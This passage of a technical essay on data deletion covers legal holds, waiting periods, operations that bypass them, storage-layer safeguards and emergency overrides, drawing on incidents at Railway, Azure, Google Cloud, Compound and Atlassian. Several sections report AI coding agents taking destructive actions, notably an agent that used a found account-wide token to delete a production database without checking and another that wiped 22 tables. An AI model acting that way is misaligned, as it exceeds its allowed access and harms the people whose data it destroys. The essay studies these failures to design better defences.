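A legal hold is a duty to keep data because of a lawsuit or investigation. It can arrive after the erasure request, so the software should check for holds when it receives the request and again immediately before each purge. Data pending deletion when the hold begins still exists, so the organisation may have to keep it. The hold should stop the purge without restoring the data to ordinary use. When the hold ends, the organisation can purge any data whose wait has run out, perhaps after a few days' notice in case someone lifted the hold by mistake.

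The best-known recent legal hold affected ChatGPT. OpenAI's published policy was to purge chats within 30 days of a user deleting them. On 13 May 2025, in copyright lawsuits brought by The New York Times and other publishers, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, or business customers under agreements that had OpenAI store no logs.

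The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Judge Wang approved in October. OpenAI resumed purging chats within 30 days of their deletion. It kept the data it had already preserved, which dated from April to September, and said only a small legal and security team could access it.

The waiting period probably explains why the starting month is earlier than the order, which came in mid-May. Chats that users had deleted since mid-April were still pending deletion when the order arrived, so OpenAI could no longer purge them. With a seven-day wait, the order would have covered only chats deleted since about 6 May. A longer wait therefore leaves more deleted data within reach of a court, a drawback missing from the earlier model.

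The order also raised a conflict of laws for European users. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so it does not cover an order from a New York court. OpenAI would have had a better argument under the exception for legal claims, though it is doubtful whether that exception covers the chats of millions of people who were not part of the dispute.

A user who deleted a chat on 1 June 2025 could reasonably have expected it to be gone by 1 July, but a court order kept it on OpenAI's servers until at least September. A company can't rule out such orders, but it can state the exception next to its deletion deadline, tell users promptly when a hold affects them, and ask the court to limit the hold to accounts relevant to the case.

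## Operations that destroy data without passing through the waiting period

A legal hold keeps data past its purge date, but data can also be destroyed weeks before that date by an operation that never starts a waiting period. Someone might delete the server that holds the data, or empty a disk without deleting it. These *equivalent operations* have the same irreversible effect as a deletion, usually under another name. Even a waiting period of the right length does not protect data against them.

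### Railway and PocketOS

Railway introduced a waiting period for deleted projects in March 2025, according to its *Project Deletion Grace Period, Railpack Improvements* (2025), and one for deleted volumes, the disks that hold customers' databases, in August. Railway's *Image Upgrades, Passkeys, Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) announced that customers could restore a deleted volume within 48 hours and mentioned no exceptions. But the wait covered only deletions made in the web dashboard. Deleting a volume through Railway's API, which lets scripts and other programs send commands, purged the data at once. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* did warn that this deletion was permanent, so a customer who read both pages could have worked out the difference.

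On 13 April 2026 a customer lost a production database by deleting the wrong volume through Railway's API, according to *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread on Railway's support forum. Two volumes were attached at the same location, which stopped the database from starting, and the customer was trying to clear the conflict. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, where Railway queues the deletion and emails a link for restoring the volume. The thread records no recovery.

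PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its database through the same command later that month. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports the account of the company's founder, Jeremy Crane. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the system when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which turned out to hold the production database. The deletion took about nine seconds. The token the agent had found gave access to Crane's whole account, the broadest of the four access levels Railway offers, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

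The command also cascaded to the volume's backup records, so the backups no longer appeared in the dashboard. Crane believed he had lost three months of reservations, and Railway's first replies suggested it could not recover them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). But Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case a data centre fails. Once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane, the company restored the data within 30 minutes. The disruption had lasted about 30 hours, much of it apparently spent reaching someone who knew the data could be recovered.

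After Crane's post about the missing delay had drawn millions of views, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour wait and also delayed the deletion of backups. Cooper called the command a "legacy endpoint" that lacked the delay, which makes the gap sound like an oversight, but earlier that month a Railway employee had told antjanlaban that the same behaviour was documented and expected.

### What the fix left out

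After the fix, deleting a volume starts a waiting period in both the dashboard and the API, but wiping one does not. In May 2026, a customer who had accidentally replaced a database volume asked Railway for help in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026). The reply explained that a deleted volume could be restored for 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it instead.

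Wiping a volume on Railway also deletes its backups, according to Railway's *Backups*. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny, a customer who tested software on volumes and often wiped them, asked how to keep the backups in case a production volume was ever wiped by mistake. Railway's Postgres documentation recommends separate exports for that purpose, because Railway intends volume backups for recovering from mistakes in the data, not from the loss of the volume.

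In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, describes losing every table in a production database to DROP SCHEMA CASCADE, a command that removes a group of tables and everything that depends on them. The customer had read about the PocketOS recovery and asked Railway to check its offsite copies. The customer was told that the PocketOS safeguards did not apply because the volume was intact and the command was valid, even though the result for the customer was the same.

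| Action on Railway | Waiting period | Effect on the customer's backups |
|---|---|---|
| delete a volume in the dashboard | 48 hours | deletion also delayed |
| delete a volume through the API | none until late April 2026, then 48 hours | deletion also delayed |
| delete a project | 48 hours | not published |
| delete an environment | none, according to staff | not published |
| wipe a volume | none | destroyed |
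| drop tables inside a database | none | none, if the customer had set them up |
| switch off point-in-time recovery | not published | recovery history destroyed |

### Other kinds of equivalent operation

The API was a second interface to an operation that already had a waiting period. Most equivalent operations are harder to spot because they have different names or act on different objects.

**Deleting a container** also deletes the data inside it. In May 2023 Microsoft updated a daily job that cleaned up old database snapshots for Azure DevOps, its service for software teams. A typo made the job delete a whole database server instead of one database, including 17 production databases in Brazil. Nobody lost data, but customers were cut off for more than ten hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Azure outage in Brazil caused by typo*.

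Railway customers have run into the same problem with environments, which group services and their data. *Accidental Deletions of live Environment*, by ebuka101, describes a company that asked Railway to restore its live environment within what it thought was the 48-hour window and learned that the deletion was final. A Railway employee gave inpacchi the same answer in *Can you restore a deleted environment?* A waiting period for each volume gives little protection if someone can delete the environment around it without a wait.

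Destroying an encryption key makes the data encrypted with it unrecoverable, so people can recover the data only until the shorter of the two waiting periods ends. If someone deletes a set of files with a 30-day wait, and on the same day deletes the key that encrypts them with a seven-day wait, the data is lost after seven days.

A failure in a system that manages encrypted data can also destroy the data while the keys are intact. During an Azure outage in January 2019, Microsoft's code dropped some databases whose owners held the encryption keys, according to The Register's *Forget snowmageddon, it's dropageddon in Azure SQL world* (2019). Microsoft restored the databases from snapshots, but the owners lost up to five minutes of transactions.

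Some commands destroy data by **overwriting or emptying** tables. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 wiped 22 tables with "migrate diff", a command meant to compare two versions of a database's structure. A filter looking for "delete" or "drop" would have let it through. Antipov reports that the tool began rebuilding the database from an outdated description, and two tables disappeared completely because the description did not include them.

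**Lowering a retention setting.** Railway's point-in-time recovery keeps a history of changes so that a customer can return a database to an earlier moment. Switching the feature off deletes the stored history, according to Railway's *Point in time recovery*. The customer only has to review and confirm the change before applying it. The live database keeps working, so nobody has a reason to notice the loss until they need the history.

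**Automatic expiry** can delete the last good copy of data without anyone requesting a deletion. HEE TIS, an NHS training system, kept only one snapshot of its search data. One night the job that made new snapshots failed, and the clean-up program then deleted the only snapshot. The service kept running, and the team raised the number of snapshots to five. This gives them more time to respond to failures, but if the program deletes snapshots by age, a long enough run of failures could still leave none. It would be safer for the program to check that a newer snapshot exists before deleting an old one.

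A limit on the number of deleted items kept can also cut a waiting period short. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, keeps deleted dashboards for up to 12 months but only 1,000 per organisation, and it removes the oldest first when the limit is reached, according to its *Restore Deleted Dashboards* (2026). A script that deletes 1,000 test dashboards would therefore push out every dashboard deleted earlier, including one deleted by mistake the day before.

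**Deletion by the provider.** In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted a private cloud, a dedicated group of servers, belonging to the Australian retirement fund UniSuper. Google staff had left one field blank when they set up the servers with an internal tool in early 2023, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024). The system filled in a one-year term that nobody knew about, and deleted the private cloud when the year was up. UniSuper received no warning because Google sends notices before deletions that customers request, and UniSuper had not requested this one.

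Accounts of the damage differ. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* reports that Google deleted UniSuper's copies in two regions and that only a backup with another provider saved the data. Google's review describes the loss of one private cloud in one region, and attributes the recovery to backups in Google's own storage service and to third-party software. Google had access to the systems but also a reason to play the incident down. In both accounts, UniSuper recovered because it had copies that the deletion did not affect.

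When a user deletes an item, some systems also remove all its earlier versions. Google found that version histories had helped it recover from some kinds of corruption but, for this reason, not from most accidental deletions. It recommends applying soft deletion to the history too.

### Developers who do not know the deletion code

Google also found that its most devastating sudden deletions came from developers working on deletion code without knowing the existing code, especially in bulk data-processing jobs. It gives no figures, but the Azure DevOps outage is consistent with this finding. The typo was in a large set of routine changes that replaced an outdated code library, and reviewers had little reason to study each line. Microsoft first ran the new version internally without trouble. The fault appeared only in environments with a snapshot old enough for the job to delete.

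AI agents are often in the position of Google's unfamiliar developer. An agent may start a task knowing only its instructions and the files it has read. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be limited to staging and had not checked. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but this one is consistent with what happened. The September 2026 loss of 48,218 files matches Google's finding even more closely, because the agent had written a clean-up script that mishandled links.

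The finding applies less well to commands that an agent runs directly, because Google's developers wrote code that somebody could review before it ran, but nobody could review the PocketOS agent's single command. Unfamiliarity is also not unique to agents, since antjanlaban lost a database through the same command at most two weeks before PocketOS did.

Google's remedy, designing interfaces that make it hard for newcomers to write code that bypasses soft deletion, also works less well for agents. Railway has taken a similar approach, with predefined tools for agents and short-lived tokens that cover only the projects a customer selects. Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. The PocketOS agent found a token on the developer's machine and called the API directly instead of using a recommended interface, and an agent that can run commands could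 do the same today if it found another token. The safeguard therefore has to work whichever route the agent takes.

### Protecting the effect instead of the command

A designer who lists dangerous commands will miss some. After the July incident, Antipov recommended requiring approval for database commands such as "drop", "truncate" and Prisma's migrations (Prisma is the tool that the agent used). This would have helped there, but someone has to update the list for every new tool. It is more reliable to define what the owner must be able to recover. With a waiting period of length W, the rule might be:

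*If an operation at time t removes, changes or locks data that the owner could read just before, the owner must be able to get that data back until t + W.*

This rule covers overwriting a file, emptying a volume, deleting an environment and destroying a key. It should also apply to backups and version histories, since the owner may need them to recover something else.

Protecting overwritten data takes more storage, because the system has to keep old versions as well as deleted items. A database that rewrites 20 GB a day would need up to 600 GB for a 30-day wait, which costs $12 a month at Google Cloud's Standard price. For a system that rewrites terabytes every hour, this could be too expensive, and the owner may have to settle for a shorter wait or periodic snapshots. With hourly snapshots, the owner could lose up to an hour of changes.

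Some exceptions are reasonable, but the designer should judge them by their effect too. Qlik, which makes data analysis software, says it immediately purges any app deleted within 45 minutes of its creation and holds older deleted apps for 14 days. This presumably avoids storing many abandoned tests, but a user can lose 40 minutes of work in one click.

### Enforcing the wait in the storage layer

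Deletions can most easily skip the waiting period when each interface has to request the delay. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* includes simplified code from Railway's original design, in which one function deleted volumes and took a setting called "delayDeletion". The function purged a volume immediately if the setting was off, or if the request lacked either the name of a user or a reference to a "patch", the set of changes that a user had approved in the dashboard.

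Missing information therefore led to the irreversible outcome. Whether or not the API used this function in April 2026, any new interface that called it without a patch would have purged data immediately. The system handled errors during the delayed deletion more safely, by clearing the volume's deletion date and reporting the failure.

A safer design puts the wait underneath every interface, in the system that stores the data:

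1. Whatever the source of the request, the storage system hides the data and records the time.
2. A separate purge process inside the storage system looks for data that has been hidden for longer than the waiting period.
3. Only this process has permission to destroy data. The dashboard, the API and the clean-up scripts do not.
4. If a record has no time or lacks other details, the process keeps the data and alerts an engineer.

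The waiting period then applies to new interfaces even if the developers who add them don't know about it. Google calls this kind of protection "lazy deletion" and considers it the main defence against mistakes by a cloud provider's own developers, and a secondary defence against mistakes by its customers.

A similar arrangement helped CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, when automation deleted many of its websites. The storage volumes were only soft-deleted, so engineers could reattach them (Barros 2023, slides), but they had to restore the websites' configuration from backups. The team disabled the automation at 15:25 and had CERN's home page back online by 21:00.

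A waiting period in the storage layer also misses some deletions. Dropping all the tables in a database reaches the disk as a series of ordinary writes, which the storage layer doesn't delay. Protecting against this requires either a wait in the database, which can keep a log of every change, or regular snapshots of the disk. docrocket-mad suggested that Railway install a trigger by default to catch destructive database commands. This would stop some accidents, but an agent with an administrator's password could remove the trigger. The storage layer also cannot save encrypted data once its key is gone, so the key service needs a wait at least as long as the one for the data.

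Every interface should report clearly that a deletion is pending. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw deleted volumes still listed after Railway's fix, concluded that the commands had failed, and kept repeating them. Repetition did no harm there, but an AI agent that made the same mistake might try another deletion method or a "force" option. Qlik's notices, which an agent can read, state whether each deletion is recoverable and, if so, the date after which the purge can happen.

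### Delaying changes to the delay

A 30-day wait offers little protection if someone can change it to one day and then delete the data. Google Cloud applies a new wait only to later deletions, which protects files already deleted but not live ones. A change that shortens the wait should therefore take effect only after the old wait has passed.

The table compares two ways to handle a request to shorten a waiting period from 30 days to seven. The change either takes effect immediately, or takes effect after 30 days and does not affect deletions already pending.

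| Deletion requested | Purge if the change is immediate | Purge if the change waits 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| day 0 | day 7 | day 30 |
| day 10 | day 17 | day 40 |
| day 30 | day 37 | day 37 |

If the shorter wait takes effect immediately, the first data could be gone on day 7. Delaying the change keeps all data until at least day 30, so the owner has the full 30 days to notice that something is wrong. A longer wait can take effect immediately because it puts no data at risk.

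The same rule should cover other ways of reducing protection, such as moving a database into a tier with a shorter wait, exempting a folder, or switching off version history. Otherwise people will use those instead. Emergencies need a separate override.

Someone still has to notice the change during those 30 days. People may notice a deleted database because an application stops working, but shortening the waiting period doesn't break anything. The system should therefore notify the data's owner when someone requests the change, and again a few days before it takes effect. Otherwise the change could take effect unnoticed, leaving the owner only seven days to catch the next mistaken deletion.

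Most people who shorten a waiting period probably mean well. Zalando's *Tale of 'metadpata'* (2024) reports that the online fashion retailer had sped up automated deletions to save money before a one-character typo in a configuration file triggered a destructive clean-up. In a cost review, the expense of keeping deleted data shows up every month, while the benefit appears only after a mistake. Delaying the change to a shorter wait by 30 days gives someone other than the person responsible for costs time to object, and it only postpones the saving.

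### A copy that the same credentials cannot reach

Even a well-designed storage layer can have a bug, and its administrators can usually bypass it. At least one copy of the data should therefore be out of reach of anyone who can delete the original. PocketOS recovered because its token could not be used to delete Railway's offsite copies, and William Baude recovered his lecture notes from a copy the agent could not reach.

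A replica gives little protection against a mistaken deletion because, as Google warns, systems that keep several copies in sync will also spread the deletion to all of them, probably before anyone can stop it. A backup in the same account is better, but it can be lost when the account is deleted or, on Railway, when someone wipes the volume. Railway also restores backups only into the project and environment they came from, so a customer who has deleted that environment may have nowhere to restore them.

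The separate copy needs its own credentials, which nobody should store on a machine where an agent works. The system that makes the copy can be allowed to add new versions but not to delete old ones. Deleting data from the original should not automatically delete it from the copy. For very valuable data, a second provider also protects against a mistake by the first.

Customers should not count on a copy that the provider keeps for its own purposes. Railway used its offsite copies to recover PocketOS's data, but docrocket-mad, who had a paid plan and no backups, could not get the same help. Customers who make their own copy know how old it is and can restore it without waiting for the provider's agreement.

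### Testing by restoring

The only convincing way to test a safeguard is to destroy something and recover it. Google advises organisations to test the entire recovery process automatically and continuously, because a backup can be empty or a restore can fail unexpectedly. The same kind of test can reveal operations that have the same effect as a delayed deletion but skip the waiting period.

A test begins with a sample volume whose contents are known, together with a backup and an encryption key. It performs one operation through one interface, such as wiping the volume through the API. Near the end of the waiting period, it tries to restore the volume, compares the contents with the original, and checks the backup and the key. If anything is missing, the operation needs a waiting period or an explicit exemption.

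Ten operations and four interfaces make 40 combinations to test, which is too many to do by hand every week but easy to automate. The list of operations should include those that people don't usually think of as deletion, such as closing an account, lowering a retention setting and letting a subscription lapse. A test of volume deletion through Railway's API would have exposed the April gap in minutes.

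The tests also need old data. Microsoft did not catch the Azure DevOps typo in its internal trial because no snapshot there was old enough to trigger the clean-up. A test system should contain items of every age that a clean-up rule might act on, or let engineers set its clock forward. It should also include resources with a fixed term, like the one UniSuper did not know it had. Engineers should rerun the tests whenever someone adds an interface or changes deletion code, since that is when Google saw its worst losses.

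### What a waiting period cannot undo

Some harm is irreversible even if all the data can be restored. In October 2026 attackers broke into Railway and decrypted secrets from up to 1.85% of customers' workspaces, or about 100,000, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). Railway believes they wanted credentials for AI services, which they could sell. Nothing had been deleted, and neither a restore nor a waiting period could have made the stolen secrets private again. Railway replaced its internal credentials and ended every user's session so that stolen credentials would no longer work. Stolen personal information, such as a medical history, can't be replaced in this way.

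An action can also have effects outside the system. A company can't take back an email from people who have read it, even if it can restore its own record of the message. It also can't take back a payment that the recipient has withdrawn, or undo a cut that a machine has made in a piece of metal. For some of these actions, the system can wait before acting. A mail system can hold a message for a minute before sending it, and a bank can hold a large transfer until the next day. The sender can cancel during that time, but the hold also delays every correct message or payment.

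A waiting period also cannot make up for the time users lose while a system is down. Microsoft lost no data in the Azure DevOps outage, and its staff noticed the problem within 20 minutes, but customers in Brazil could not use the service for most of the day.

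## Emergencies in which waiting does harm

People who want data destroyed at once often have a good reason. Someone may have posted a password on a public website, or a forgotten program may be running up a bill of thousands of dollars a day. Neither problem should be left for 30 days, but destroying data is rarely the quickest way to stop the harm. Usually a reversible step can stop it first, and the deletion can then go through the ordinary wait.

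| Emergency | Need within minutes | Reversible step | What only destruction can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaked password or key | it stops working | revoke it and issue a new one | nothing |
| illegal or intimate content | nobody can view it | block access and seal a copy | material the holder may not lawfully keep |
| malware | it stops spreading | quarantine the software, isolate the machine | nothing urgent |
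| personal data published by mistake | strangers can't read it | take the page offline | nothing urgent |
| runaway bill | the charges stop | stop the machine, keep its disk | any charges that last until the purge |
| full disk that has stopped a service | free space | add storage or move data | space on a machine nobody can extend |
| court order to destroy | people stop using the data | move it to a sealed area | the destruction, by the court's deadline |
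| equipment about to be seized or lost | its new holder can't read it | lock it, with the key kept elsewhere | a key stored on the equipment itself |

### Leaks, malware and runaway bills

GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* tells developers who have published a password to revoke or replace it first, which may be enough. Deleting the file takes longer and achieves less, because the password is still in every copy that other people have downloaded. Rewriting the project's history to remove the password can also destroy colleagues' work and show people with old copies where to find it.

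Many owners never take this first step. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, retested a set it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of them still worked in January 2026. A waiting period before deletion can't explain this, since it doesn't stop anyone from revoking a password.

The password must be revoked at the service that accepts it. Google's Secret Manager lets customers reversibly disable a stored password, as Viswanathan and Babenko explain, but this only stops applications from fetching it. A thief who already has the password can still log in.

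Leaked encryption keys need different treatment. If a thief has both the key and the encrypted files, destroying the owner's copy of the key locks out only the owner. It is better to block access to the files, re-encrypt them under a new key, and destroy the old key after the ordinary waiting period.

When AWS finds a customer's access key in a public place, it automatically restricts the key without disabling it. The restrictions block some of the actions a thief might use to create resources or reach data, while the customer's own systems keep running. They are partly meant to limit fraudulent charges, but AWS says they do not affect existing resources, so the owner presumably still has to stop any machines the thief has already started.

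Stopping a machine eliminates most of its cost. Suppose, using invented prices, that a faulty script starts 100 machines at $3 an hour, each with a 500 GB disk that costs $0.10 per GB per month. The machines cost $7,200 a day and their disks about $164. Stopping the machines and keeping the disks cuts the bill by about 98%, and the owner can then check the disks before deleting them. Azure's Managed HSM is an exception because its hourly charges continue until it is purged.

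Malware should be isolated. PyPI, the main public library of Python software, used to respond to it by removing the whole project, which destroyed the project's history. PyPI can now quarantine a suspicious project, which prevents people from easily installing it while staff investigate (PyPI, *Project Quarantine*, 2024). If the report was false, staff can restore the project with its history intact (PyPI, *Safety and security engineer year in review*, 2024).

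Deletion also can't help people who have already installed the malware. PyPI's *Incident report litellm telnyx supply chain attack* (2026) describes malicious releases of two popular packages that stole credentials as soon as someone installed them. Removing the releases protected later users, but anyone who had already installed them had to replace their credentials. They also had reason to disconnect the affected machines and keep the disks, which might show what the malware had taken.

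The same reasoning applies to personal data published by mistake. Taking the page offline stops new readers from seeing it there, and asking search engines and other sites to remove their copies may limit the remaining exposure. Destroying the organisation's own record does neither, and staff may need that record to work out whom to warn.

A full disk is the only case in the table where soft deletion does not help, because hidden files take up as much space as visible ones. Engineers can add storage, move old files to another machine, or pause the program that is filling the disk. If they have to purge something, they should start with temporary files. They should also check whether an intruder filled the disk deliberately.

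### Illegal material, court orders and seized equipment

Platforms have to take some illegal content down within hours, but the law may forbid them to destroy it. The European Union's terrorist content regulation requires them to preserve removed content for six months, and a court or authority can extend that period during an appeal. In the US, the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) requires online services to preserve the child abuse material they report for one year, up from 90 days. An employee who purged that material in a hurry could destroy evidence.

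A private person who comes across such material is in a different position. US law gives people a defence to a possession charge if they had fewer than three items and, promptly and in good faith, either took reasonable steps to destroy them or reported them to the police, without keeping them or showing them to anyone else, according to the text reproduced by TRAC, a research centre that publishes US government records. Someone who finds an image on a second-hand laptop and leaves it in a 30-day bin instead of reporting it could lose this defence.

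A court order to destroy data seldom has to be carried out within minutes. If the order allows 14 days, the company can seal the data on the first day and purge it after a seven-day wait. This leaves time to check that the order is genuine, covers this data, and doesn't conflict with a legal hold. If the company purged everything on the first day and then won an appeal, it could not get the data back.

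Equipment about to be seized or lost is the hardest case, because its owner may never get another chance to act. If the data is encrypted and the key is stored elsewhere, the owner can disable the key and switch off the machine, which may otherwise still hold a data key in memory.

Disabling the key may not be enough if the person who takes the equipment also has an administrator's password, because they could enable the key again. AWS customers who imported their own key material can instead delete it from AWS and import it again later. AWS describes this deletion as temporary and reversible, but an intruder without a copy of the material could not undo it. This is safe only if the customer deletes just the material, not the KMS key itself, and is certain of having a good copy.

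Erasing a laptop is not a destructive operation if a complete copy of its data exists elsewhere. However, destroying data before a lawful seizure may be a crime.

### When only destruction will do

Three kinds of emergency remain in which someone may have to destroy the only copy at once:

- Equipment is about to fall into hostile hands and contains both the data and the key that unlocks it.
- The holder may not lawfully keep the material even under seal, because possession is a crime or a court has ordered immediate destruction.
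- A system is failing or exposing data, and nobody can hide the data, move it or add storage in time.

Most companies will rarely face any of these emergencies, though an embassy or a newspaper's foreign bureau has to plan for the first. Preparation makes the third rarer, because a team that already has spare storage and a sealed area can use them within minutes.

Sealing has weaknesses, though. The attackers who broke into Railway in October 2026 decrypted secrets the company stored, and the court order against OpenAI covered chats that users had already deleted. Neither thieves nor courts can obtain data that has been destroyed. This is a strong argument for destroying rather than sealing data that would do great harm if it leaked and that nobody would miss.

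The earlier cost model supports immediate deletion for such data. If a mistaken deletion would cost only $500 and the first example's other figures stay the same, the best wait is zero once each day of waiting costs $1 or more. For a file of strangers' medical details, the daily risk of a leak could easily cost that much. But the organisation can work this out in advance and put the data in a tier with no wait, so deleting it doesn't require an emergency procedure.

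Contracts can also set strict but foreseeable deadlines. A client may demand proof that a supplier has destroyed its data, and the supplier can't truthfully certify this while a sealed copy exists. If the contract allows 30 days, a 14-day wait fits. If it requires destruction on the day the contract ends, then before accepting the data the supplier should either negotiate a later date or agree to have no wait.

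The most serious practical objection is that some systems can't isolate anything. In an old database with no way to hide a single record, everyone with a login can read the record until someone deletes it. Staff could copy it to a sealed area before deleting it, but only if one exists. An organisation that relies on reversible steps therefore has to build and test them beforehand. It also has to give every sealed copy a purge date, or the data may remain there for years.

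### Compound, 2021

A delay can also hold up the reversible step. Compound is a lending service that runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Holders of its COMP token vote on every change to those programs. Compound's published rules set aside two days for review, three for voting and two for a timelock, a waiting period before an approved change takes effect. Every change therefore takes at least a week, which gives users time to withdraw their money if they object.

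On 29 September 2021, an update to Compound called Proposal 62 took effect. It changed how Compound divided its COMP rewards between lenders and borrowers, but a bug let some users claim far more than they had earned. Within hours, users had claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any fix would take seven days.

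Leshner first put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, the amount the faulty program held. But the governance newsletter Tally explains that more tokens kept flowing into it from the main reserve. On 3 October he announced that another 202,472.5 COMP were affected, which brought the total to about $160 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *DeFi platform's mistaken token giveaway climbs to $160 million*. This total must have included tokens nobody had yet claimed.

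Within hours of the bug's discovery, a community member proposed suspending the rewards. The proposal won the vote, but its author cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that claim COMP automatically. A different fix took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) describes the situation on 14 October. The dollar values below use a price of $300 per token, close to the price in Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* (2021).

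| Tokens | COMP | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| wrongly claimed, then returned | 163,000 | $49 million |
| wrongly claimed and still missing | about 200,000 | $60 million |
| exposed to the bug but never claimed | 130,000 | $39 million |

The Compound case shows the harm that can result when one mandatory delay covers every change, including the one that would stop a loss. It does not show that a waiting period before deletion is dangerous, because Compound had deleted nothing and the harm came from a delayed repair. The delay also did not prevent the bug in Proposal 62 from taking effect. Voters approved the proposal by 729,781 votes to none, and the overpayments began only after it took effect.

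Compound already had an emergency power, but it didn't cover rewards. A "pause guardian" could stop new deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidations, but could not restart them or block withdrawals. *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) describes the guardian as a group of four to six people chosen by the community, and concludes that its power was not a full emergency shutdown.

A power to pause reward claims would have stopped much of the loss. Users wrongly claimed about 363,000 COMP in all, roughly 195,000 of it after the first 168,000. A pause on the first evening could have prevented those later claims, worth nearly $60 million, although users returned some of the tokens anyway. It could not have fixed the bug or recovered tokens already claimed, and it would probably have disrupted the same outside services as the cancelled proposal. But the repair could then have gone through the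 normal week of review and voting without further losses.

Later incidents give some idea of how quickly such a pause can take effect. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examined 52 emergency interventions on blockchains. The median time to contain an incident was about 30 minutes when a fixed set of keyholders could act, and 60 to 90 minutes when a delegated committee had to. Interventions that needed a vote took days to weeks. The keyholders were faster but had a lower success rate than the committees (38% against 54.4%), though the two groups may have faced different kinds of attack.

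The trading service Balancer had set its power to pause some token pools to expire after a fixed time, to reassure users that nobody could interfere forever. An attack in November 2025 succeeded in older pools where this power had expired. In newer pools where it was still active, the team paused trading and contained the loss.

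## Building the emergency override step by step

In the few emergencies that only a destructive operation can resolve, someone needs a way to shorten the usual delay. Adding a second mode to the delete command is the easiest way to provide this, but it can go badly wrong, as it did in Atlassian's 2022 outage.

### An override that is only a setting

The script that deleted 883 Atlassian sites had two modes. Staff used one for everyday work, and it marked things for deletion but left them recoverable. Atlassian's technology chief, Sri Viswanath, explained in a post quoted by TechRadar that the other mode, "permanently delete", was for data the company had to remove for compliance reasons. According to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, he wrote that the script ran in the wrong mode and with the wrong list of identifiers. Either mistake alone would have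 done much less harm, because the wrong list in the recoverable mode would have left the 883 sites pending deletion, and the right list in the permanent mode would have deleted an obsolete app.

Trial runs did not catch the wrong list. The script passed in a test environment where the customers' identifiers did not exist. It then worked correctly on 30 live sites, using identifiers that staff had collected before the misunderstanding, according to Atlassian.

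The mass deletion began at 07:38 and ended at 08:01. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script used a standard workflow, so the first warning was a customer's support ticket at 07:46. Staff declared a major incident at 08:17 and traced it to the script at 08:53.

With a one-hour wait in the permanent mode, a cancellation at 08:53 would have saved only the sites deleted after 07:53, about 307 of the 883 if the script worked at a steady pace. If staff had instead paused all purges at 08:17, before they knew the cause, they would have saved every site. If the hour had started only when the whole batch was complete, the 08:53 cancellation would also have saved every site, with eight minutes to spare.

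AWS Secrets Manager, which stores passwords and other credentials, has a similar setting. The service normally holds a deleted secret for 7 to 30 days, but the option "ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery" skips the wait and makes the secret unrecoverable. AWS's *DeleteSecret* lists a single permission for both kinds of deletion, so anyone who can delete a secret can also force the deletion, unless the customer writes a separate rule against it. A forced deletion also returns no "not found" error if the secret doesn't exist, so someone who misspells the name of a leaked password may believe they deleted it.

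AWS (2018) added the option to simplify automated jobs that delete and recreate secrets, and also recommends it to customers who want to reuse a deleted secret's name without waiting a week. Neither use is an emergency. Once someone has put the option in a script, every later run skips the wait. An AI agent that gets a "name already in use" error can find the option in the documentation and add it to its next command.

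### From the request to the approval

A better override puts several steps between the request and the purge, as an invented case can show. At 02:00 on a Saturday, a server at an unstaffed pumping station has 8 GB of free disk space. An engineer has remotely paused the station's cameras, but the control software still writes 4 GB an hour, so the disk will fill at 04:00 and the pumps will stop. Nobody can fit a larger disk until 10:00 on Monday. The disk also holds 600 GB of old camera recordings that someone soft-deleted a few days ago, and most of their 30-day wait remains.

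The engineer first lists the exact files to purge. The control software will need 224 GB before Monday's visit, so purging 240 GB of recordings is enough and the other 360 GB can stay. The request should contain this fixed list rather than a search such as "everything in the bin", because a search can match different files by the time it runs.

Such a search led to an outage in February 2026 at Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic for other companies' websites. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) reports that the company unintentionally withdrew some customers' blocks of internet addresses, which cut off their services. *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) explains that a clean-up program requested the entries pending deletion but left the filter's value blank, so the server ignored the filter and returned every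 entry.

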